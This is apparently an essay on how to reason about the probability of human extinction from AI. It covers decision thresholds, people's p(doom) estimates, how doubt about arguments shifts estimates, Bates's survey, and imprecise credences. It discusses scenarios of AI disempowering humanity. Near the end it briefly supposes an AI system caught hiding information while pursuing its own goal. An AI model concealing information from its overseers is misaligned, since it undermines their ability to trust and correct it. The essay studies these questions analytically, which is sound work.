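In *The Bayesian mindset*, Holden Karnofsky considers travel insurance that costs $10 and would refund a $500 air fare. He thinks there is about a 1% chance that he will need it, so it is worth $5 to him and he shouldn't buy it. A traveller who dislikes probabilities still has to decide whether to buy the insurance, and if she cares only about money, it is worth buying only if the chance she will need it is above the break-even point of 2%.

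Decisions about a dangerous technology have break-even points too. Suppose a year's delay would halve the chance of extinction, and the benefits lost in that year are worth a thousandth as much as humanity's survival. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of extinction is above 0.2%, because halving a 0.2% risk lowers it by one in a thousand. When a government decides whether to delay, it is therefore treating the risk as either above or below 0.2%.

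This doesn't reveal what the government believes, because it might doubt that the delay would help or put a different value on the benefits. The government also doesn't need an exact figure, since 0.01% and 0.1% lead to the same decision here. But to base its decision on the risk, it has to judge whether the risk is above or below the threshold.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued in *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade-offs*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people who refuse to estimate something because it can't be measured precisely usually end up giving it no weight. He wrote that rough estimates are better than none. One commenter replied that a person who doesn't make an estimate needn't follow their gut. They can suspend judgement about the consequences and act on other moral reasons, such as a duty or a promise, and the theorems about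 consistency don't forbid this. That seems right, but it doesn't help someone who wants to take a risk because extinction is unlikely.

### Does dismissing the danger need support too?

Chappell says that when other philosophers confidently dismiss the risk from AI, he usually can't tell whether they think the risk is negligible or think it should be ignored even though it isn't. He finds both views unreasonable.

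Against (b), *X-Risk Agnosticism* argues that someone who doesn't know how to estimate existential risk should divide her credence among the available methods. Some, such as relying on humanity's long survival, give a low estimate, and others, such as deferring to worried AI experts, give a high one. If she is 90% confident in methods that put the risk near zero and 10% confident in methods that put it at 10%, her overall credence is about 1%. To get below 0.1%, she would have to be more than 99% confident in the methods that put it near zero, which is a strong opinion for someone who doesn't know how to estimate the risk.

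Chappell considers any probability from about 0.1% to 5% this century reasonable for people who know as little as he does, and he leans towards 1%. He admits that these are "basically made-up numbers" and that better-informed people might reasonably go outside the range. He compares the danger to that of a nuclear reactor, which he would want to have safety engineers even if the chance of a disaster in his lifetime were less than 1 in 1,000.

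His *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, from January 2026, needs even less. It says that we should allow at least a 1% chance of artificial superintelligence within a decade, and that we can't be confident humanity would survive it for long. He concludes that the risk deserves urgent research and precautions. Someone who accepts the 1% figure and is 90% confident that humanity would survive superintelligence should put the chance of extinction from it at 0.1% (10% of 1%), not 1%.

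One commenter on the post thought the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1% without strong evidence, and that existing language models aren't such evidence. Chappell replied that saying something will happen is very different from saying it has a 1% chance, and that a decade of astonishing progress in AI isn't just any decade. Another commenter pointed out that far more professors believe in Hinduism than in the imminent arrival of superintelligence, and asked whether Hinduism should therefore get a more than 1% chance of being true.

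This last objection is fair. If we give 1% to every alarming idea that has some intelligent supporters, we will soon have more of them than we can act on, and we can't give 1% to more than a hundred ideas that exclude one another. Chappell agrees that some claims deserve a credence near zero, so his argument doesn't establish a minimum figure for extinction. It does show that a very low figure needs reasons. Those reasons are sometimes excellent, as they are for asteroids, but our inability to foresee the effects of AI isn't a good reason for a very low figure.

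### What people hear when someone says "unlikely"

In 1951 the Central Intelligence Agency circulated an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that wrote it, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said he meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the other members of his own board, who had all approved the wording, and their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance.

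Kent wanted the agency to give such words fixed meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has done this in its reports, where "unlikely" means a chance below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%. The psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested this system in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They gave people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability the author had in mind. The answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, differed a good deal from person to person, and varied with people's politics and views on climate change. Budescu and others repeated the study in 24 countries in 2014 and found the same pattern. People came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the words.

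If readers of extinction forecasts do the same, those who see "very unlikely" will tend to imagine too high a risk. But even a reader who knew the IPCC's definitions couldn't tell whether "exceptionally unlikely" meant 0.9% or one in a billion. In the example of the year's delay, the break-even point was 0.2%, so a government couldn't use the phrase to decide what to do.

Alexander argues for using numbers in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He imagines engineers who conclude that people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. People are also very unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, but the three differ plainly in how unlikely they are. The engineers could invent more phrases to tell them apart, or they could use percentages, which amount to a hundred phrases whose order everyone already knows.

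In his view, giving a percentage doesn't imply any particular amount of knowledge, just as answering "no" didn't in his example of vaccines and monkey blood. The percentage describes how likely the outcomes are relative to each other, and the quality of the evidence is a separate question. He also rejects the complaint that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning, because a probability is the result of reasoning, good or bad. Reporting that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% chance of catastrophe is like reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. In both cases, anyone who wants the arguments behind the conclusion has to read them separately.

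Some people object that there is no such thing as "the" chance of a one-off event. Alexander answers by pointing to what good forecasters achieve. If a forecasting team says there is a 17% chance of a president's impeachment, an oil trader who relies on figures like that will do better over the years than one who picks numbers at random. If someone still insists that 17% isn't really a probability, Alexander is willing to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way. The argument is persuasive about impeachments, because the team has a record on many similar questions. He then uses the same word for his own 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100, although nobody has a record on questions like that.

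### The numbers people give

The best-known estimates are in *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord, who was also one of the three researchers who estimated the limits on natural extinction risk. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and other outcomes, within the next hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars together | 1 in 10,000 |
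| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI that does not share human goals | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| **All causes** | **1 in 6** |

The table is consistent, since its separate figures give a total of about 18% if the causes are independent, which is close to 1 in 6. But most of that total comes from the entries with the least evidence behind them. The estimates for natural risks are based on geology and humanity's long survival, but they add almost nothing to the total. Ord considers unforeseen dangers over thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, an estimate he can't have based on study of the dangers themselves.

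Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The total would be about 6% if all of them were three times too high, and about 47% if all were three times too low. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he said that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he did not draw up a new table of estimates.

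Estimates for AI vary much more. Most of those below come from two September 2026 Axios articles, *Here's how AI could kill us all* and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

| Person | Estimate | Of what? |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI scientist | No figure, but "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust | Doom |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI scientist | 10–20% | AI taking control, or extinction |
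| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Elon Musk, head of several technology companies | About 20% | Doom |
| Scott Alexander, in 2024 | 20% | AI destroying all humans before 2100 |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | Doom |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. The figures also cover different periods, so nobody should rank them without checking the dates. Hubinger's 10% is lower than Alexander's 20%, but a 10% risk per decade would add up to about 54% by 2100 if it stayed constant. Few people expect it to stay constant for that long, so the 54% doesn't show what Hubinger thinks about 2100.

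Hinton has given a figure of his own, but he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". He was more confident about a much wider range. In an interview reported in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he said the chance that AI takes over is very likely above 1% and below 99%. He also said that pretty much all the experts can agree on that, though at least one, Yampolskiy, does not.

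### Do the numbers claim too much?

Stating a guess as a percentage may make it seem more reliable than it is, because percentages usually come from people who have measured something. In the comments on Chappell's 2024 post, titotal complained that some quantified analyses are only "vibes" with a number attached, and said it was sensible to prefer estimates based on strong evidence. Chappell agreed that nobody should trust numbers blindly.

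Press coverage of Hinton's estimate supports the complaint. One of the two Axios articles quotes his remark about wild guesses. The other omits it and presents the 10–20% as the chance of human extinction, though Fortune quotes him using the figure for an AI takeover. Alexander is right that people can ask how much evidence there is behind a number, but most of them see it in a headline and never get the chance to ask. Axios also reports that people understand these figures differently. Inside an AI laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. People elsewhere hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of a catastrophe.

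Bayesians reply that someone who says "unlikely" is guessing too, from the same poor evidence. She is harder to criticise because her readers can't tell how unlikely she means. One of Chappell's readers defended numbers based on vibes by saying they are at least easier to attack than vibes without numbers. Critics could dispute Carlsmith's 40% for a particular premise because he had written it down, which they can't do with Cowen's "pretty unlikely".

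I think this reply succeeds against people who use vague words to make a definite recommendation. If Cowen's advice to go ahead depends on extinction being unlikely, he should tell his readers roughly how unlikely it has to be. The reply is weaker against people who have no definite opinion. Someone may be sure only that the risk is between 0.1% and 20%. Her most accurate answer is that range, because "5%" would report a belief she doesn't have, and Kent's colleagues could each have taken "unlikely" to mean something different.

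## Does doubt about our models raise or lower the risk?

Estimates of extinction risk come from arguments that can be wrong, and doubting those arguments can lower or raise an estimate. Cowen lowers his because he distrusts long arguments for doom, while others raise theirs because they distrust experts who call a technology safe. Both can be correct, because they doubt different figures.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is "the argument is sound", the probability we want is

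P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". P(X | A) is the argument's estimate of the probability of the catastrophe, and P(X | not A) is the probability if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we think the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the report is sound and the catastrophe happens is then about one in a billion, and the chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

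Suppose an argument puts the chance of extinction at 90%. We give the argument a 60% chance of being sound, and if it is unsound, we would put the chance of extinction at 1%. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4, or about 54%.

| The argument's figure | Chance that it is sound | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
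| 90% | 60% | 1% | 54% |
| 90% | 60% | 50% | 74% |
| 5% | 60% | 1% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 60% | 20% | 11% |

The result is a weighted average, so it lies between the argument's figure and the fallback. Doubt raises a very low figure and lowers a very high one, because almost any fallback is less extreme. For a figure in between, such as 5%, the same amount of doubt can raise or lower the estimate, depending on the fallback.

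The fallback can differ from what someone believed before she heard the argument, because a flaw can be informative. It is alarming if a safety report fails because physicists have misunderstood gravity, but if it fails because somebody rounded a number badly, the conclusion is probably still true. The fallback has to be an average over both kinds of flaw.

### How often do scientific arguments fail?

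As evidence on the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues cite Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues, who found in 2007 that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database. Those researchers estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many papers with serious flaws are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

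People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1 to 2% of the time, although they know that a mistake could kill someone. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, and audits of working spreadsheets found errors in around 88% of them. Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that someone assessing a risk gets a simple calculation wrong.

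These figures come mostly from medicine and business, and many of the errors would not change a conclusion. Most of the 11%, for instance, were rounding or copying errors. The retraction estimates come closest to the input the formula requires, since editors usually retract a paper only when the flaw is serious.

An argument can also fail because its model leaves something out or its background theory is wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody had yet discovered the heat from radioactive decay, so his calculation did not include it. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

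The nuclear designers were working in a mature science and knew how much was at stake. Arguments about the risk from advanced AI, whether they conclude that it is high or low, have no comparable theory behind them. A 40% chance that such an argument is seriously flawed is therefore a more realistic assumption than 1 in 1,000.

### The particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York, physicists considered whether it might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole planet into the same kind of matter. One influential analysis used an argument with about 30 steps to put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimate.

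The argument did have a gap. It relied on the harmless record of cosmic-ray collisions, and in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the analysis had ignored that only survivors can observe such a record. They corrected for this and found a risk below one in a trillion a year, so the flaw had not hidden a danger. One case can't establish a general rate, but it illustrates why the probability of disaster given a flawed argument may be low even when the chance of a flaw isn't.

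The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was that it might make black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it in 2008 with three arguments. First, any black holes it made should evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones that got stuck in the Earth. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

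A sequence like this is much safer than a single argument. If three independent arguments each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail only one time in a million. These three aren't fully independent, since a fundamental mistake about gravity could undermine more than one.

Giddings and Mangano's paper gave no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. With odds that low, practically all the risk comes from the possibility that the physicists have made a mistake.

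Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of disaster had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume such a low chance without further argument, and wanted more analysis before the collider started.

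A physicist could argue for a fallback well under 0.15%, because a mistake in the report wouldn't be enough to cause disaster. The collider would also have to make black holes, and they would have to survive and grow fast. That seems a good reason, though this argument might be flawed too. The collider has now run for years without harm, as we would expect whether the risk was one in a million or 10⁻⁴⁰.

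Ord and colleagues argue that we need not fear dropping a pencil just because no argument can be certain. Their reason is that nobody can describe how dropping it might end the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should take safety reports at face value, the report's estimated risk of one in a billion still rises to about one in 10 million.

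### How uncertainty thickens the tails

A forecaster can be unsure of a number in her model as well as of the model itself. If she expects 3°C of global warming, and her uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C, the chance of more than 6°C is about 0.13%.

But she may not know the spread. If she thinks 0.5°C and 1.5°C are equally likely, she still expects 3°C, and the average spread is still 1°C. Yet the chance of more than 6°C is now about 1.1%, more than eight times as high, and nearly all of that chance comes from the 1.5°C spread. The increase is greater for more extreme warming, with the chance of more than 7.5°C about 200 times what it was.

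The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman made this idea central to the economics of climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that we can't learn enough from experience about events far outside it to rule out the wide curves. The distribution of outcomes therefore has a "fat" tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially as they get worse.

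He illustrated this with climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. From 22 published studies he took a rough 5% chance that it exceeds 7°C and a 1% chance that it exceeds 10°C. He then allowed for gases that warming itself would release from frozen soils and elsewhere. In a simple formula,

warming = 1.2°C / (1 − *g*)

where *g* is the strength of the feedbacks. A *g* of 0.83 gives 7°C and a *g* of 0.88 gives 10°C. Adding 0.067 to *g* for the released gases turns 7°C into 11.5°C and 10°C into 22.6°C, because the formula now divides by something close to zero. Weitzman rounded these to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C within about two centuries. He called the figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Climate scientists have since narrowed the range, and in 2021 the IPCC judged it very likely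 that the sensitivity lies between 2 and 5°C.

Weitzman's more controversial result, the "dismal theorem", is that fat tails can make expected harm grow without limit. If each level of disaster is ten times as bad as the one before and a twentieth as likely, each adds half as much to the expected harm as the last, and the total stays finite. If each is instead a fifth as likely, it adds twice as much as the last, and the total has no limit. Cost-benefit analysis then gives no sensible answer unless someone sets a limit on how bad the end of civilisation would be, and the answer depends heavily on that limit.

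William Nordhaus, the best-known economist of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Fat tails aren't enough. As he explained in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), people must also regard losses as infinitely bad as their consumption approaches zero. In his simplified version, the expected loss is finite only if

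α < *k* + 2

where α measures how strongly people dislike large losses and a low *k* means a fatter tail. With α = 2.5 and *k* = 1.5 the loss is finite. With α = 3.5 and *k* = 1 it is infinite.

Nordhaus thinks the assumption about consumption leads to absurd choices. Under it, society would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. He also argued that data on ancient climates put an upper limit on climate sensitivity, and that past collapses in consumption don't show a fat enough tail. He concluded that nobody had yet found decisive evidence of fat enough tails.

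His objection is strong against infinite expected harm, but it doesn't refute the thickening of the tails. Anyone who treats an uncertain spread as known will underestimate the chance of extremes, though good data can limit the error, as they did for climate sensitivity.

Doubt about our models can raise or lower the probability of extinction, depending on whether our estimate falls short of the threshold for extinction or past it. If the threshold is one standard deviation above our estimate, a normal distribution puts the probability at about 16%, and doubling the spread raises it to 31%. If our estimate is already one standard deviation past the threshold, the probability is 84%, and doubling the spread lowers it to 69%. So someone who thinks AI will probably turn out well should usually become more worried when she realises how little she knows, and a confident pessimist should usually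 become less worried.

### A low median and a high mean

Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI is fairly safe, with a 0.1% risk of extinction, and a 10% chance that it is very dangerous, with a 50% risk. The median risk is 0.1%, but the overall probability of extinction is the mean, 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.1%. The mean is about 51 times the median because almost all of it comes from the 10% chance that AI is very dangerous.

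Bates (2022) used a similar difference in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* to argue that people overestimate the danger. He asked 42 readers of AI risk forums to estimate the probability of each step in a scenario close to Carlsmith's. The questions assumed that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can.

| Step, given the ones before | All 42 | The 14 who called themselves experts |
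|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It gets the chance to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
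| **All six multiplied** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |

Bates then took one person's answer to the first question, another's to the second and so on, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%. One very low answer makes the product low, even if another answer is very high. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% give about 1.3%.

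The plain average of the 5,000 results was about 10%. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is based on the geometric mean of the odds, an average that gives much more weight to very low results.

If the results describe possible worlds, 1.6% can't be the probability of catastrophe. Bates found a risk of at least 50% in about 5% of them, and those cases alone contribute about 2.5%. The probability is the plain average of the results, as in the example with two kinds of AI. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds for combining several people's opinions, partly because it treats 99.99% as far more confident than 99%. That is a reasonable way to summarise a group's opinions, but it doesn't justify treating them as possible worlds.

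Mixing answers from different people can also lower the average. Suppose one person gives every step 10% and another gives every step 99%. Their own totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we draw each answer at random from one or the other, the average falls to 2.6%, because most draws combine several of the first person's low answers with some of the second person's high ones, a set of views neither person holds. When Bates kept each person's answers together, at readers' request, the plain average of the survey rose from about 10% to about 17%.

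Bates acknowledged that the method fails when answers to different steps are related, and that the essay tested only one way of dividing the scenario. The second limitation matters at least as much as the first, because a survey about safeguards that must all hold would have produced many low estimates of the chance of survival instead.

The calculation is still useful as a reminder that a 10% estimate may mean the risk is probably small but could be enormous, rather than about 10% whatever the facts turn out to be. In that case, research to find out which it is would be very valuable.

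### Which arguments do people hear?

If 1,000 clever people look for a way that some new technology could kill everyone, and each has a 1% chance of coming up with a persuasive but mistaken argument, it is practically certain that at least one will. Those who find nothing probably won't write about it. The existence of a persuasive argument for doom is therefore weak evidence, because we should expect to find one even if there is no danger. How well the argument stands up to criticism is better evidence.

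Arguments also spread unevenly. If people pass on alarming arguments three times as often as reassuring ones of the same quality, someone who hears nine alarming arguments and three reassuring ones has no reason to think that alarming arguments outnumber reassuring ones overall.

In Bates's survey, the experts' answers implied a much higher risk than those of the whole group. Bates attributed this to selection, since people are unlikely to spend years studying a danger they think is imaginary. But the experts may also have become more worried because of what they learned, and a survey of 42 people can't separate the two explanations.

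Vague concepts are another reason for caution. The physicists' 30 steps used exactly defined terms, whereas arguments about AI use words such as "goal", "power" and "intelligence", which are clear enough for people and chess programs but less so for machines that nobody has built. A word's meaning can shift slightly between steps without anyone noticing. If each step has a 5% chance of going wrong in this way, the chance that all 30 steps hold is only about 21%, compared with 99.7% for the physicists' argument at its assumed error rate.

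This justifies a large discount to the estimated risk, but doesn't reduce it to zero. If extinction is 90% likely when the argument is sound and 1% likely when it isn't, a 21% chance that the argument is sound still gives an overall probability of about 20%.

Reassuring arguments deserve the same suspicion. Ord and colleagues warn that people who build models tend to reach the answer they want, so a project's supporters tend to find it safe and its opponents tend to find it dangerous. Companies that sell AI run many of its safety tests, and a lot of their money depends on people believing it is safe. The argument that people will adapt to AI because they have always adapted to new technology relies on treating ploughs and machines that might make their own plans as the same kind of thing.

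Selection affects the two sides of the argument less evenly here. Few people bother to write a careful essay explaining why something won't kill everyone, so good reassuring arguments may be scarce only because the people who could write them spend their time on other things. Those who do write them often have a stake in the outcome.

Ord and colleagues recommend having two teams assess a risk, one trying to estimate the danger objectively and the other trying to show that it is real, and criticise each other's work over several rounds. They also recommend independent replication, and checking a model's predictions about smaller, more frequent accidents against the record. These methods would also help in assessing alarming arguments, although checking against the record is harder for AI takeover, which has few smaller precedents.

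Even if alarming and reassuring arguments deserve equal distrust, that distrust changes their estimates by very different amounts. Suppose an alarming argument gives a 90% probability of extinction, a reassuring one gives 1 in 100,000, and each has a 60% chance of being sound. If the fallback, meaning the probability we would use if an argument is unsound, is 1%, the first estimate falls to 54% and the second rises to 0.4%, which is 400 times its original value but still low. With a fallback of 20%, the estimates become 62% and 8%. Someone who trusts neither argument at all has only the fallback, and may doubt that any single number for it is justified.

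## If no single number is justified, what should one believe?

Someone who can't justify a single credence in extinction could give a range, refuse to use probabilities, or report how much evidence there is on each side. Even if no single number is justified, Cowen's argument works only if at least one of these alternatives lets her call extinction unlikely.

### Credences as ranges

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes a stranger who pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is it that the next thing will be toothpaste? Nobody has statistics on such bags, and there is no symmetry that would let us apply the principle of indifference. An answer of 54% seems no better than 18% or 91%. Many philosophers, though not Elga, think a person's credence here should be imprecise and cover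 a range, perhaps from 10% to 80%.

The usual model of an imprecise credence is a credal set, which contains many probability functions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members together represent one person's beliefs. Each member gives every claim a precise probability. The lowest of these is the claim's lower probability, and the highest is its upper probability. When new evidence arrives, each member applies Bayes' rule separately.

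The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2005 that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On this view, even a perfect reasoner with such evidence would be wrong to settle on a single probability.

Joyce distinguishes the balance of the evidence (how far it favours one side) from its weight (how much of it there is). Credal sets can show the difference between a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias, since the credence in heads is exactly 50% for the fair coin but can run from 0 to 100% for the other. Defenders of precise credences answer that new evidence already moves the credence in heads by different amounts for the two coins. That is true, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the fair coin.

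Some ranges can be calculated. Suppose two safeguards against a dangerous AI system each have a 10% chance of failing, and nobody knows how the failures are related. The chance that both fail is 0 if one always works when the other fails, and 10% if they always fail together. Multiplying the two figures to get 1% assumes that the failures are independent. Without evidence for that assumption, one can only report a range from 0 to 10%.

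### When does a range allow the word "unlikely"?

Someone whose credences in extinction range from 0.1% to 60% can't call it likely or unlikely, because the range includes probabilities well below 50% and others above it. She could call it unlikely only if every probability in her range fit that word, which under the IPCC's definition means an upper probability below 33%.

Someone whose whole range lies below 1% can call extinction unlikely, but she needs evidence for ruling out every higher figure. Lowering the 60% figure to 1% would take evidence about 150 times as likely if humanity is going to survive as if it isn't. Even the asteroid search falls well short of that. It had a 95% chance of finding a dangerous asteroid, so finding nothing was only 20 times as likely if no asteroid was coming as if one was.

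She can't justify a single number by taking the middle of her range, because nothing in the evidence favours one kind of middle over another. The midpoint between 0.1% and 60% is about 30%, while the geometric mean is about 2.4%.

A serious problem with very wide ranges is that evidence may not narrow them. Suppose someone knows so little that her committee includes every credence above 0 and below 100%. She then gets evidence that is a million times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. A member who started at one in a billion is now at only 0.1%, and others started even lower, so the range still reaches down toward 0. Evidence against extinction likewise leaves the top of the range near 100%. Philosophers call this belief inertia. It would stop her from calling an asteroid impact unlikely even after a thorough search had found no threatening asteroid.

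To learn anything, someone who holds a range of credences has to leave out some extreme ones. Others can then ask why her range starts at 0.1% rather than 0.05%, which is much like the question that made her give up single numbers. She could make the ends of the range vague, but she would still have to say roughly where they are.

Ranges are also harder to grade than single numbers. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster always expects her best score from reporting exactly what she believes. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler 2016) uses a theorem that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities, such as ranges.

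### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks no perfectly rational person has imprecise credences. His argument resembles the one about sure losses, but here the person misses a sure gain. In his example, someone whose credence in rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80% knows she will be offered two bets, one right after the other. She cares only about money, and her opinion about rain won't change between the bets.

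| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Gain $5 | Gain $5 |

Bet A loses $5 on average if the chance of rain is 80%, and bet B loses $7.50 on average if the chance is 10%, so she seems free to reject either one. But if she rejects both, she gives up a guaranteed $5. A person with a single credence would never reject both, because she would reject A only if her credence in rain were above 60%, and B only if it were below 40%.

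The obvious reply is that she should plan ahead. She knows that both bets are coming and that taking both leaves her better off than taking neither, however the bets turn out, so she should rule out any plan that rejects both. Elga objects that once she has rejected A, her choice about B is the same as if nobody had offered her A, because her beliefs and the money at stake are the same. If she may reject B when it is the only bet, he sees no reason why she may not reject it now, since someone who cares only about money doesn't mind breaking a plan.

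*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) replies that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud, 2013) agrees that an acceptable rule gives the right result for the two bets, but sets a more elaborate puzzle that such people will find harder to avoid. For ordinary purposes, planning ahead seems good enough, since people often keep to plans and lose nothing by keeping to this one.

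Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't show that extinction is unlikely. He says that a rational person must have a precise credence, but not that the evidence always determines which one. Two people with the same evidence could perhaps rationally give extinction probabilities of 0.1% and 60%.

The dispute continues. In July 2026, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, used Elga's paper to dismiss a worry about unawareness. The worry is that our actions have so many consequences we haven't thought of that we have no impartial reason to prefer one action to another.

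### Something not on the list

A Bayesian can allow for possibilities she hasn't thought of by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on my list". But the catch-all is hard to use, because Bayes' rule requires her to say how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true, and the catch-all doesn't predict anything in particular.

Suppose someone gives 60% to AI being safe for reasons she understands, 20% to its being dangerous for reasons she understands, and 20% to a catch-all for everything else. She then sees a test result that had a 50% chance under the first hypothesis and a 10% chance under the second. Her credence in the first hypothesis rises to 94% if the result was impossible under the catch-all, but falls to 58% if it was certain. She can't say how likely the result was under the catch-all, because she doesn't know what the catch-all contains.

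She also needs a way to revise her credences when she thinks of a new possibility. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, in which the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. If she thought one of them twice as likely as another, she still does after adding a third.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, who wrote about growing awareness in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) and related work, reject this as a general rule. In one of their examples, a man's partner says she has to work late, but he sees her going into his best friend's house. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair rather than just being friends. Then someone suggests a possibility that had never occurred to him, that they are planning a surprise party for his birthday. This makes an affair much less likely compared with friendship, because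 friends would plan a party.

The same thing can happen with AI. A researcher who catches a system hiding information might conclude that it is pursuing a goal of its own. If a colleague suggests that it is imitating something in its training data, she may have to reconsider all her earlier explanations as well as add the new one.

Steele and Stefánsson think people can still reason when there are possibilities they haven't listed, because they learn from experience which situations tend to surprise them. A surgeon can expect her list of complications to be nearly complete for a routine operation, but not for a new one. So it may be reasonable to have an opinion about how likely the catch-all is without knowing what is in it.

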